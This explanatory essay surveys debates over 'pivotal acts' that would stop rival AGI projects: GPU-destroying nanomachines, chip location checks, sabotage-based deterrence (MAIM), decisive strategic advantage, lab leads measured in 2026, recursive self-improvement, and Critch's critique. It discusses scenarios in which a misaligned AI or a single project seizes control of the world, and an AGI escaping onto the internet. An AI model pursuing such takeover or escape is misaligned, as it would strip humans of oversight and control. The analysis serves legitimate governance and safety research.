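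Christiano disputes the claim that one AI must stop everyone else from building AGI. He thinks aligned AI could reduce the danger by advancing alignment research, demonstrating convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and taking up the resources and opportunities that an unaligned AI would need to grow. These could help a great deal, though a reckless developer could ignore the research and demonstrations and build AGI anyway. So his proposal is a good non-overpowering solution, but it doesn't show how a weak AI could prevent AGI.

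People could stop AGI from being built without the help of AI, but they have not been willing to. A government with long-range missiles could already destroy the few factories that make the most advanced chips, which one of Yudkowsky's readers proposed as a pivotal act that needs no AGI. This might start a world war, and the chips already in use would keep working. But if the American and Chinese governments were convinced of the danger, they could negotiate a halt to chip production instead. In that sense a weak pivotal act exists, but nobody has persuaded the governments to perform it. A GPU-burning AI would mainly make their consent unnecessary.

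An AI strong enough to overcome every rival could probably also do great harm. Regardless of how AI learns, an AI that can break through any laboratory's defences can break through those of the laboratory that built it. A reader once suggested nanomachines that would attack only malevolent AGIs, and other developers might welcome them as free insurance. These nanomachines would still be powerful, so their safety would depend on choosing the right targets, and a mistake in the definition of malevolence could be disastrous.

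Christiano disagrees mostly about the order of events. He expects AI to become useful for alignment research well before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. He also expects the first great technical projects to come from AIs that developers train on small tasks with quick feedback and then combine in large collaborations, with many people involved at first. Developers could therefore practise most of the work safely. This is a reasonable answer for a project such as designing a new material, but it is less reassuring for burning GPUs, because a practice attack on other people's property would alert the owners, who would prepare for the next one.

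No one can prove that a pivotal weak act does not exist. A long, fruitless search is evidence that there is none, but few people have searched, and some may keep their ideas private. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he had in mind an act for which an AI would be easier to align than for burning GPUs, but he did not describe it. His argument is convincing against the possibility of an AI that could defeat everyone by force yet would hurt nobody if it went wrong. It is much weaker against the possibility of a modest AI that helps willing governments enforce a ban.

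### How long would prevention last?

Burning every GPU once would not end AI development, because the factories could make more. If the factories burned too, companies might need a decade or longer to rebuild them. Yudkowsky would not call that pivotal, because a generation later the world would be back in the same position. One of his readers disagreed, arguing that if AI were going to kill everyone in six months to two years, having ten years instead would give people 5 to 20 times as long.

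Researchers would still remember how to build AI, and they could improve their algorithms in the meantime. If, for example, the computing needed to build AGI halved every two years, a developer would need only about 3% as much after ten years. AGI could therefore become possible again before the new factories restored the old supply of chips.

A lasting ban therefore requires continued enforcement. Yudkowsky considers nanomachines that melt today's GPUs and keep preventing anyone from networking new ones. That would suspend AGI development until somebody chose to lift the ban. But the operators would have to police the whole world indefinitely, and the nearest government would have a strong motive to arrest them and seize their AI. Yudkowsky has said he does not see how a laboratory could realistically get into this position, even if it had solved alignment. He doubted that the main laboratories'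 owners or host governments would knowingly go along with it.

Even if the ban on rivals held forever, the people in charge might be unable to use the time. *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* illustrates this with a story about people who increase their own intelligence in stages, testing each new method on only a quarter of the group as a precaution. They build a limited AI that uploads them and permanently removes the threat from competing projects. They then plan to take as long as they like to examine a popular design for an AI that would govern the world. But the most recently enhanced members discover that the last method has changed their values, and the rest of the group can vote to exclude them if it finds out. The changed members will influence the governing AI only if the group launches it soon, and they may be clever enough to persuade everyone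 else that waiting is dangerous.

A hurried launch would be dangerous because a design can have a terrible flaw that nobody notices for years. The story's example is a well-known proposal for an AI that would act on humanity's combined wishes. One version turned out to give extra influence to people who want to hurt others. The enhanced group might miss such a flaw despite their intelligence, because building an AI that pursues a goal and judging whether the goal is good are different skills.

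The author admits that every detail makes this story less likely, but the same pressure could arise from ordinary politics. Suppose citizens control the limited AI and can launch a governing AI only with a two-thirds majority. If 70% favour one design and their share falls by one percentage point a year, they will lose the required majority in a little over three years, so they have a reason to hurry even without a competitor. A rule requiring a long delay before any launch might help, provided the same majority could not repeal it. How long a preventive solution remains useful therefore depends on politics among the people who control it, as well as on how well it restrains everyone else.

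### Chips that report where they are and what they do

Other preventive measures would control chips without destroying them. The most capable models require huge numbers of specialised chips, which are much harder to copy or conceal than software. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the chips to uranium, which governments track to keep nuclear weapons from spreading.

A trusted server could check a chip's location by sending it a random number, which the chip would sign with a secret key and send back. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer. A government could use several servers to check roughly whether a chip was still where its buyer had promised to keep it. A stricter design would require a new licence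 every few months and switch the chip off if none came.

Hendrycks and colleagues treat adding a location feature to a chip's built-in software as a well-defined technical task. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifying a chip's location as an open problem. Both can be right, because adding the feature is easier than making it work against an owner who wants to cheat. If a smuggler extracts the chip's secret key and copies it to a computer near the server that checks its location, the chip will seem not to have moved. Reliable location checks therefore depend on tamper-resistant hardware, which the paper also lists as an open problem.

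Tracking the location of chips would help keep them from terrorists, but it would not stop their lawful owners from building AGI. Somebody would also have to check what the chips were doing, and the same data centre can train a new model one week and answer customers' questions the next. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could inspect the code and commands on site and report only whether the owner was following the rules. A human inspector might learn trade secrets or military information, whereas the AI could be deleted after reporting. Both sides would still have to trust that nobody had tampered with the AI.

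These tools were at an early stage in 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, described recent verification work as early but promising. Arnold objected that AI inspectors did not yet exist and might not exist until after AI had passed critical thresholds. Reuel and colleagues call many of the tools they list hypothetical and do not claim that anyone can build them.

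Better algorithms would weaken these controls too. Suppose building AGI takes 1,000 units of computing, inspectors notice any project larger than 100 units, and the amount required halves every year. After a little over three years, a developer could build AGI without the inspectors noticing. They could lower their limit, but they would then have to examine many more universities and ordinary businesses. Reuel and colleagues warn that hardware for monitoring dangerous projects could also enable unreasonable surveillance of legitimate users. An automated inspector that reports only a verdict would reduce this danger, as long as its owners could not secretly change what it looked for.

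A government can order chip makers within its jurisdiction to add such features, and it can block exports to buyers who refuse them. It needs further legal powers to inspect private data centres at home, and it can inspect a rival country's data centres only if the rival agrees, normally by treaty. If it controls the licences itself, other countries may fear that it will switch off their chips in a trade dispute, which will give them a reason to make their own.

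### Deterrence by sabotage

States could also stop one another by threat. Hendrycks and colleagues call their version *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Suppose the United States plans an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with full autonomy and design their own successors. China has reason to fear this whether or not the Americans keep control of the AI, because an uncontrolled AI would endanger everyone and a controlled one may give the United States weapons that make China's nuclear deterrent useless. Each country therefore threatens to disable the other's project before it succeeds, and if each believes the other's threat, neither starts one.

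Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists by default. Large data centres are hard to protect, and putting one deep underground could take three to five times as long and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars. To keep the standoff from turning into a war, they recommend that states make clear in advance how their responses would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and share enough information to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service.

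Sabotage may be possible, but the threat of it deters only governments that expect it to be carried out. Hendrycks and Khoja conceded in September 2025 that people did not yet widely regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expected that to change as security officials came to understand the danger. They also agreed that "AGI" is too vague a threshold for a threat. MAIM is therefore a way to prevent a bid for superintelligence, and a country could build AGI without triggering it.

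Arnold's main criticism is that states cannot reliably tell how far their rivals have got. They can observe chips and data centres from outside, but not a better algorithm. Progress could come in sudden bursts, and American intelligence agencies might have to watch many laboratories at once. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack. The United States could also miss a real breakthrough and respond too late. Spying would add to the tension because an agent who can monitor a project can often steal from it.

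Even quite accurate intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a rival has 50 large AI projects, of which one is a real bid for dominance. An agency recognises the real one 90% of the time and wrongly suspects each of the others 10% of the time. On average it will raise 0.9 correct alarms and 4.9 false ones, so about 84% of its alarms will be false. A government that attacks after every alarm will mostly attack harmless projects, but waiting for certainty may mean acting too late.

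Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that openness about data centres would improve the information. They add that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. MAIM did not create the information problem, but it prevents superintelligence only if governments can solve that problem, and a government that is hiding a project does not want to help.

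Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state loses its AI programme whether it gives in or is sabotaged, so it may as well continue in case the sabotage fails. In a simple model, let *G* be what a state gains if its project succeeds, *L* what it loses through sabotage compared with stopping voluntarily, and *p* the chance that sabotage works. If stopping counts as zero, continuing is worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*G* > *pL*, or *p* < *G*/(*G* + *L*). If *G* is 100 and the state would lose only the 10 it has spent, sabotage must have a 91% chance of success to deter it. If *L* is also 100, a 50% chance is enough.

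Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and that its rivals could respond more and more severely. In the model, both of these increase *L*. They also say that MAIM would be useful even if it didn't completely stop the state, because it could push the state towards slower and less risky methods. This is plausible, but mild sabotage may not deter a state, and sabotage severe enough to deter it may start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a nuclear power with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

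Other critics doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. Wildeford examines it in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and he and Oscar Delaney have argued that retaliation would be less reliable than in the nuclear case and that a victim might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM relies on stopping a project in advance, not on punishing anyone afterwards, so the saboteur does not have to be identifiable. This reply succeeds for disabling the project, but an anonymous attack makes it more likely that the victim will blame the wrong country and retaliate against it.

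MAIM can begin without a treaty, because each state can make its threat alone. A political leader still has to authorise the sabotage and defend it to allies and voters. Rehman and colleagues call the threat "unilateral and coercive", whereas Hendrycks and Khoja regard it as self-defence against a rival's attempt to gain total power. Other governments' responses to an attack will depend partly on which description they accept. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM will last for some years, until states can replace it with a more stable verification system.

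### Is any preventive measure purely technical?

None of these measures would work through technology alone. The GPU-burning AI comes closest, because it could disable chips without anyone's consent. But its operators would have to keep control of it while governments tried to stop them, and somebody would eventually have to decide whether to lift the ban. An operator strong enough to make that decision while ignoring everyone else would have an overpowering solution.

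Chip controls and deterrence depend on institutions from the start. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "tame" technical tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from "wicked" problems, which keep changing as people respond to each attempted solution. Adding location checks to chips and preparing the means of sabotage are tame tasks. The wicked problems include enforcing export controls, reporting suspicious shipments, confirming that owners have retired old chips, and agreeing on what would justify sabotage.

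Better technology could still make the social problem easier. Two governments that distrusted each other could agree to stop if reliable location checks and inspections led each to expect that it would catch the other cheating in time to respond. Without verification, each would have to trust the other's word.

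## What would one project need in order to overpower the social problem?

A project with a safe AGI would need a *decisive strategic advantage* to impose safety on other developers without their consent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses this term in *Superintelligence* (2014) for superiority in technology and other resources great enough for complete domination of the world. The superiority required depends on how capable everyone else is. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have been sufficient in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

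An overpowering solution has four requirements:

1. a lead long enough that nobody catches up before the project prevails;
2. a way to turn the AI's abilities into control over other people's laboratories, chips and armies;
3. alignment that still holds when the AI has that much power;
4. acceptable intentions in whoever gives the orders.

A project that lacks either the lead or the means of control will fail, perhaps after starting a war. A project that has both but lacks alignment or good intentions is more dangerous. If alignment fails, the AI ends up in charge, and if the AI obeys owners with bad intentions, the result is a dictatorship. Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" covers only the lead and the means of control, so a tyrant or a misaligned AI could have one too.

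### Turning ability into control

Readers of Bostrom's book discussed historical examples in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group. One reader proposed the Spanish conquest of the Americas, in which Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each led a few hundred men against an empire of millions and won. Others objected that the Spaniards had accidentally brought diseases to which their opponents had no immunity, and that many local rebels had joined them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied that an AGI could also win through allies, for example by advising one side in a world war. But the rebels helped the Spaniards because they misjudged what would happen to them afterwards, and a project could not count on its allies to make the same mistake.

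Another example was the American monopoly on atomic bombs after 1945. One reader thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities while only it had the bomb. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had lost much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942 and had recovered. Grace added that the United States was already a large part of the world, and that a small group within the bomb project would have found it hard to take over. An AI company today is more like that small group than like the United States. It has a technology that others lack, but its staff and data centres are within reach of a government with an army.

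One estimate in the readers' discussion was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. A reader thought this was too strict, because the team could steal what it needed or overcome only the most important armies. Christiano answered that even a 10,000-fold increase would give the team only a modest fraction of the world's output, and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought AI was better suited to production than to war, which requires expensive equipment and personnel. He therefore considered an economically dominant firm more likely to have its property confiscated than to get away with stealing everyone else's.

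The largest AI developers now spend far more than a billion dollars a year, so they would need a smaller proportional increase. A project that spent $100 billion would need only a 100-fold increase to match the billion-dollar team's 10,000-fold one. But such a project would be impossible to overlook, and Christiano's main exception depends on surprise. If AI research suddenly became the most important resource in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. He considered this unlikely, and thought clearer communication could make it less likely, since governments that expected the change would act before it happened.

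### How the speed of progress changes the requirement

Bostrom's case for a decisive lead rests largely on speed. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, summarises his reasoning: the growth of an AI's intelligence equals the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. Once the AI does most of the work itself, the effort grows with its ability, so progress accelerates unless improvements get harder just as quickly. Bostrom concludes that the "takeoff" from roughly human to far superhuman ability will probably be fast or medium, though he does not exclude a slow one. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* explains that by "fast" he means days or even hours. But Grace noted that until the AI does most of the work, most of its improvement comes from the outside world, so the outside world is probably improving about as fast.

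In a postscript to his essay on Arbital, Christiano considers what a takeoff of days or weeks would mean for safety. The first developer might take over the world before anyone else caught up, which would easily solve the social problem. Such a fast takeoff would also make the technical problem easier, because the safe AI could be very inefficient. If it were a tenth as efficient as an unsafe one, it might take ten weeks to prevail instead of one, which would matter only if competitors were close behind.

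A simple model extends his example to slower progress. Let *T* be the time that an unsafe AI would need to prevail, *e* the efficiency of the safe AI as a fraction of the unsafe one's, and *L* the safe project's lead over a rival that uses unsafe AI. The safe project finishes after *T*/*e* and the rival after *L* + *T*, so the safe project wins if *L* > *T*(1/*e* − 1). The table shows the lead it needs.

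| Time an unsafe AI would need to prevail | Safe AI 90% as efficient | Safe AI 50% as efficient | Safe AI 10% as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | Less than a day | 1 week | 9 weeks |
| 6 months | 3 weeks | 6 months | 4.5 years |
| 2 years | Less than 3 months | 2 years | 18 years |

If an AI could prevail in a week, a careful project with a lead of a few months could win even with a very inefficient design. If prevailing took two years instead, the same design would require a lead of 18 years. The model overstates the leader's chances because it assumes that rivals neither steal the leader's work nor join forces against it. They would have much more opportunity to do both in two years than in a week.

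Christiano thinks the fast case is unlikely. He also describes a slower route, in which an especially safety-conscious project uses safe but inefficient AI and keeps a large lead until somebody develops AI that is both safe and efficient. He lists this among the social solutions because it works only if the most careful project is also the most advanced and stays that way.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, used historical cases to argue that one project could gain a decisive advantage even during a gradual takeoff. He planned to publish an improved version but never wrote it. While responding to critics, he realised that the original argument "made a big mistake". The conclusion may still be true, but it needs a different argument.

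### What happens if nobody can win quickly?

The alignment researcher Seth Herd considers slower progress in *If we solve alignment do we die anyway*. He expects the first AGIs to follow their owners' orders, partly because people who run AGI projects like power. At first such an AGI would be too weak to build nanomachines that melt GPUs, so its owners would have to hack and sabotage rival projects, then watch the whole world for new ones. The attempt could fail or escalate to nuclear war. A company might not dare to try. A government would be more willing, but its attack would also be more likely to start a war.

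If nobody stops AGI from spreading, many people will soon own one that can improve itself. Any of them could order it to hide, build robot factories underground or far from Earth, and develop weapons that nobody can stop. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others even though all would be better off if they cooperated. When players meet repeatedly, they can punish a betrayal in the next round. But each new AGI owner is another person who might attack, and the others may never get a chance to punish an attack because whoever attacks first probably wins.

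One commenter saw a contradiction in this, arguing that if the first attacker can defeat all rivals for good, the first project could have performed a pivotal act, and that if the act is too hard, an attacker can't keep new rivals from arising either. Herd agreed that the same abilities serve both purposes, but answered that a feasible act may still be bloody, so decent people will put it off and the person with the fewest scruples will tend to move first. Timing also supports his case, because an AGI that can't defeat anyone this year may be able to next year, when a dozen other people own one.

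Herd's argument depends on attack being easier than defence. He cites Eli Tyre, who argues that a pre-emptive pivotal act is necessary if future weapons favour the attacker or the more intelligent side, and if people can develop them cheaply or secretly. Both Tyre and Herd think this is likely. If defence is easier, the world is safer from a first strike, but a careful project can't overpower anyone either. Nuclear weapons are a partly reassuring precedent because the countries that own them have avoided nuclear war, though Herd points out that there are only nine such countries.

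After the discussion, Herd changed his forecast to expect that the first groups with AGI would attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one, before self-improving AGI spread. None of the commenters' alternatives seemed workable to him. He thought people could survive with a handful of superintelligent AIs under a few governments, but not indefinitely, unless the AIs found ways to cooperate that no human has thought of.

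His remaining hope is that the danger will become obvious to the first people who discuss world politics with a superhuman AGI. They would declare a global moratorium on AGI development, offer other governments a share of the benefits, and use their AGI to enforce the ban with as little force as possible. Then they would use the AGI to work out how to give an AI good values of its own, and put such an AI in charge before somebody ruthless seized control. This plan is less violent than a surprise attack because the group would seek other governments' agreement, "at least on paper". But the group would still need a large enough lead to enforce the ban on anyone who refused.

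### How large were leads in 2026?

Nobody has a good measure of how much more powerful one AI project is than another. The nearest substitute is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates by combining many tests into one score per model. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

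A company can stay ahead by replacing its own model, so these figures understate how long companies lead. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.5 Pro seven weeks after GPT-5.4 Pro, and the newer model scored higher. Even so, the leading laboratory has changed every few months. Globaia, a website that presents Epoch's data, counts 12 such changes since GPT-4. The competition was still close late in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released by mid-November, reached only second place on a different index (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

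Developers outside the leading companies are further behind, but not by much. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. This counts an open model as having caught up if the older closed model is not significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, or about seven months of progress, since Epoch AI estimates that the highest score has been rising by 14 points a year. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from 4 to 14 months.

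Leads this short would be enough only if AI could prevail very quickly. In the model above, a project with a seven-week lead and a safe AI half as efficient as its rival's unsafe AI wins only if the unsafe AI would need less than seven weeks to take over the world. If the safe AI is 10% as efficient, the limit falls to less than six days. With a four-month lead, the limits are four months at 50% efficiency and about two weeks at 10%.

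However, a lead in test scores is not the same as a lead in power, partly because of measurement error. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, but either score could plausibly be several points higher or lower. Companies also keep some of their best models private, so the true leader may be further ahead than outsiders can tell. Epoch AI says its estimate of the gap between open and closed models may be too small for this reason, and because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones.

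Even a perfect test of an AI's ability would not measure the other things a project needs to take control, such as chips and military force. Suppose one company's AI is slightly better than its rival's at every task, but the rival has ten times as many chips. The rival can run many more copies and may get more work done. Neither company has an army, and each company's government could order it to hand over its model. A small difference in score can also correspond to a large difference in power. An AI that is just able to break into military networks could threaten every government, while one that scores a point or two lower on the index could just fail to break in and threaten none of them.

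### Could AI research widen the lead?

A project with a lead of a few weeks might lengthen it by having its AI do AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several of the AI companies' own measurements, which suggest that AI already does a lot of this work. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, its Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

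These are large changes in how much the companies use AI, or in how well it does on particular tasks, but they don't show how much faster AI improves as a result. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise points out that recursive self-improvement requires the improvements from one cycle to add to the capacity for the next, and that more AI participation in research does not prove this is happening.

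Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate whether it is. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. They ask when this loop would produce a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps speeding up without any additional researchers or computing power. The condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

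1. the return to research, meaning how much algorithms improve when research effort grows;
2. how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable;
3. how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the response of capability to algorithms at about 6.5, on a scale based on the ECI. The remaining number, the effect of capability on research productivity, must therefore exceed 1/6.5, so each additional ECI point has to make research about 15% more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

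The actual gain per point seems to be smaller than 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI did not clearly make engineers more productive. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. If so, each point raised their productivity by 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9%. At 15% per point, it would have risen about ninefold.

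Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and its errors may not cancel out. The fourfold gain is probably too high, because it comes from engineers' own estimates and faster engineering does not speed up all of research equally. But 9% is an average over more than a year in which the gain per point was probably rising, so the latest value may be higher. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is more confident that AI will take over the research. In May 2026 he estimated a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI would be able to build its own successor without human help.

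An acceleration could make a short lead decisive without making it longer. Suppose two projects follow the same path seven weeks apart, and the amount of work their AIs can do doubles every 28 weeks. The leader can do about 19% more than its rival. If the doubling time shrinks to one week, the leader can do 128 times as much with the same seven-week lead. Cunningham and colleagues similarly warn that small gaps in technical skill between companies or countries could become large gaps in power.

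But the acceleration may stop early. If training an AI has two stages that each use half the computing power, and AI researchers can improve only one of them, training becomes at most twice as efficient, even if that stage ends up needing no computing power at all. Progress then stalls until somebody improves the other stage, which gives rivals time to catch up. Experiments may also become a bottleneck, since an AI can think of new algorithms much faster than a limited number of chips can test them. Some improvements help only in very large training runs, so a project with too few chips might gain little from even brilliant algorithms.

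The AI might also improve at the wrong things. Cunningham and colleagues expect a near-term acceleration to be strongest in tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. A project whose AI was superhuman at these might break into other companies' computers, but it would also have to deal with governments, run factories and predict how frightened people would react. Its AI may be no better at those tasks than the project's staff.

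A project that needs more chips also needs more data centres, and other people can refuse to have them built. The project therefore still depends on people it hopes eventually to overrule. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

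## What are the risks of planning a pivotal act?

A laboratory that intends to stop all its rivals by force has to prepare for years before its AI is strong enough. During that time it hires staff, raises money and deals with governments, and some of the people involved will learn what it intends. Andrew Critch argued in 2022 that the intention does harm long before anyone acts on it, and even if nobody ever does.

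### Critch's case against the intention

Critch's target is a laboratory that plans to use its AGI to shut down every other AGI project. Its methods need not injure anyone. It might hack into competitors' computers and delete their data, send tiny robots to destroy their chips, flood the media with AI-written campaigns against them, or threaten to do these things unless they close. He expects the trouble to develop roughly as follows:

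1. The laboratory has to recruit people who are willing to violate other people's property, or who at least tolerate it.
2. These people distrust outsiders, and outsiders notice. Other organisations become reluctant to work with the laboratory or support it.
3. As the staff grows, colleagues know each other less well. Anyone who doubts the plan starts to look like a possible defector, so the laboratory becomes hard to manage.
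4. Employees leave for other companies and take their knowledge of the plan with them. Rivals learn that they may be attacked, and fear for their own safety as well as their property.
5. Rivals now have more to lose by coming second, so they hurry and take more risks.
6. When the laboratory finally has a powerful AI, its staff feel pressure to use it before somebody stops them, whether or not it is ready.

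The fourth and fifth steps require only that rivals believe in the plan. A laboratory that could never build a chip-destroying robot might still frighten its competitors into skipping safety tests. For the same reason, Critch worries about jokes that some company should "melt all the chip fabs" as soon as it has AGI. He had often heard people say this, and a listener who doesn't know the speaker can't tell whether to be alarmed. At least a dozen people had told him they meant it.

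These predictions are untested. Critch said that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to hold this philosophy, so no laboratory's history could confirm or refute him. The first two steps are the least certain, because armies and intelligence services also recruit people for hostile work, and many of them keep allies. But they have a legal mandate and a government behind them, which a private laboratory would lack.

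Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable computers quickly without explosives, for emergencies such as an AGI that has escaped onto the internet, but he objects to AGI developers planning to do this themselves. A city may want a bomb squad but would not want one run by a company that sells explosives. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he treats the lack of a safe, weak pivotal act as a reason for no single actor to attempt one.

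### Does the danger justify acting alone?

Critch had heard the same argument for pivotal acts from dozens of people. They argued that AGI could kill everyone unless its makers align it with great care, and that if the first laboratory to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. They concluded that the first laboratory should use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware.

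He accepts the premises, except that he would write "if the world lets other projects continue". With that change, the conclusion no longer follows, because someone else might stop those projects. Before a company has AGI, it will probably develop other abilities that surprise people. It can show these to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible, and those outsiders can then help bring in regulation. The argument for a pivotal act assumes that the company must do everything itself at the last minute.

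The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied with the example of gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous to study them. People had proposed plenty of rules for it, and scientists had demonstrated frightening results. Everyone knows what a plague is, and nobody stands to make a fortune from the research, yet the world had not banned it. Wentworth asked why governments that had failed at this would succeed with AI, where the dangers are harder to see and the profits are enormous. Another reader told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, and said that until then his proposal was a fairytale about what people would not need to do in a brighter world.

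This is a serious difficulty for Critch's alternative, but it does not show that acting alone would work better. Wentworth also claimed that it would, estimating that aiming to act alone raised the chance of success by several orders of magnitude, even after allowing for everyone else's hostility. Critch replied that Wentworth was judging the act without considering the years of preparation it would require. Wentworth conceded that the preparation would cause problems but said that the two plans still had to be compared, which Critch had not done. Wentworth's own comparison consisted only of his estimate. A third participant noted that both men could be right, since regulation may be extremely hard but still necessary because a forcible act by one laboratory would be worse.

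Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, argues in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, writing as So8res (2022), that someone can be willing to act without thinking it a good way to run the world. He says it would be great if a healthy and competent worldwide collaboration were steering the transition to AGI, but since there is none, the job of preventing a catastrophe falls to whoever is in a position to do it. He also doubts that a committee would do the job well, judging by how committee-run institutions perform today. On this view, a laboratory that could prevent extinction but declines to, out of respect for other people's property, has also made a choice whose consequences everyone bears.

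Wentworth defended the same point with a hypothetical harmless virus that would make people immune to all other viruses. He thought that someone who could release it obviously should, if it worked as advertised, because normal approval and distribution would take at least a decade and people would keep dying in the meantime. He suspected that many opponents of pivotal acts were just reacting to something that sounded like a villain's plan.

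One commenter argued that nobody should found a company to commit a pivotal act, but that decent people who find themselves with a sufficiently powerful AI should use it to commit one. The commenter wanted to keep the option open while avoiding the harms Critch describes. On this view, having such an AI would be evidence that others were close behind and that regulation had failed. The norm would also give decent people no reason to race each other, since they should be equally happy for another decent person to get there first.

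The weak point is the assumption that decent people can recognise one another. Critch had pointed out that laboratories also compete to apply their own theories of how to make AI safe, and each may think the others' theories will kill everyone, in which case they would race despite good intentions. Also, nobody is likely to gain the ability to disable the world's chips without preparing for it, so some of the planning would have to happen anyway.

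### Does "pivotal act" turn a hard problem into a harder one?

Jan Kulveit, who has worked on gradual disempowerment, objects to thinking in terms of pivotal acts as well as to planning one. He calls the concept a "wrong-way reduction", meaning that it replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that turns out to be harder. Reducing the risk from AI is messy because it involves companies, governments, markets, engineers and many kinds of system. Finding an act that stops all other AGI projects is a much clearer problem, and people can brainstorm answers such as nanomachines. But Kulveit thinks the clearer problem may be impossible to solve, whereas people could make progress on the original one.

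Kulveit also thinks that drawing one sharp line leads people to draw others. In his view, somebody who divides acts into pivotal and non-pivotal will go on to divide AI systems into strong ones that can perform a pivotal act and weak ones that can't, and then divide tools for understanding AI into those that work on weak systems and those that work on strong ones. He would rather look for forces that push in a good direction, such as profit, professional culture or the usefulness of a theory. For example, he expects developers to want some parts of alignment for their own reasons, since aligned systems often perform better, though he does not claim this will be enough.

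A skeptic of pivotal acts challenged readers to name one from the past three billion years. A critic replied that history is a poor guide here because AGI is new. Someone who follows the general rule that "heroic acts rarely improve complex systems" will get no warning the one time it fails. The critic saw no smooth path from 2022 to a good future without deliberate, major actions along the way. He argued that pivotal acts look harder than vague long-term processes only because people have described them concretely enough to see the difficulties. If somebody wrote down the steps by which culture and profit were supposed to prevent extinction, those would look difficult too.

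Kulveit answered that he had never said heroism makes no difference, only that most safety comes from elsewhere. His critic's demand for concrete steps is still fair, because Kulveit names forces but does not say how strong they would have to be, or by when. The same criticism applies to defenders of pivotal acts, who have not described one they would actually recommend.

### How fear and rivalry affect a race

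Critch's claim that frightened rivals take more risks is consistent with a mathematical model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill *c* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum *µ*. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

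A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

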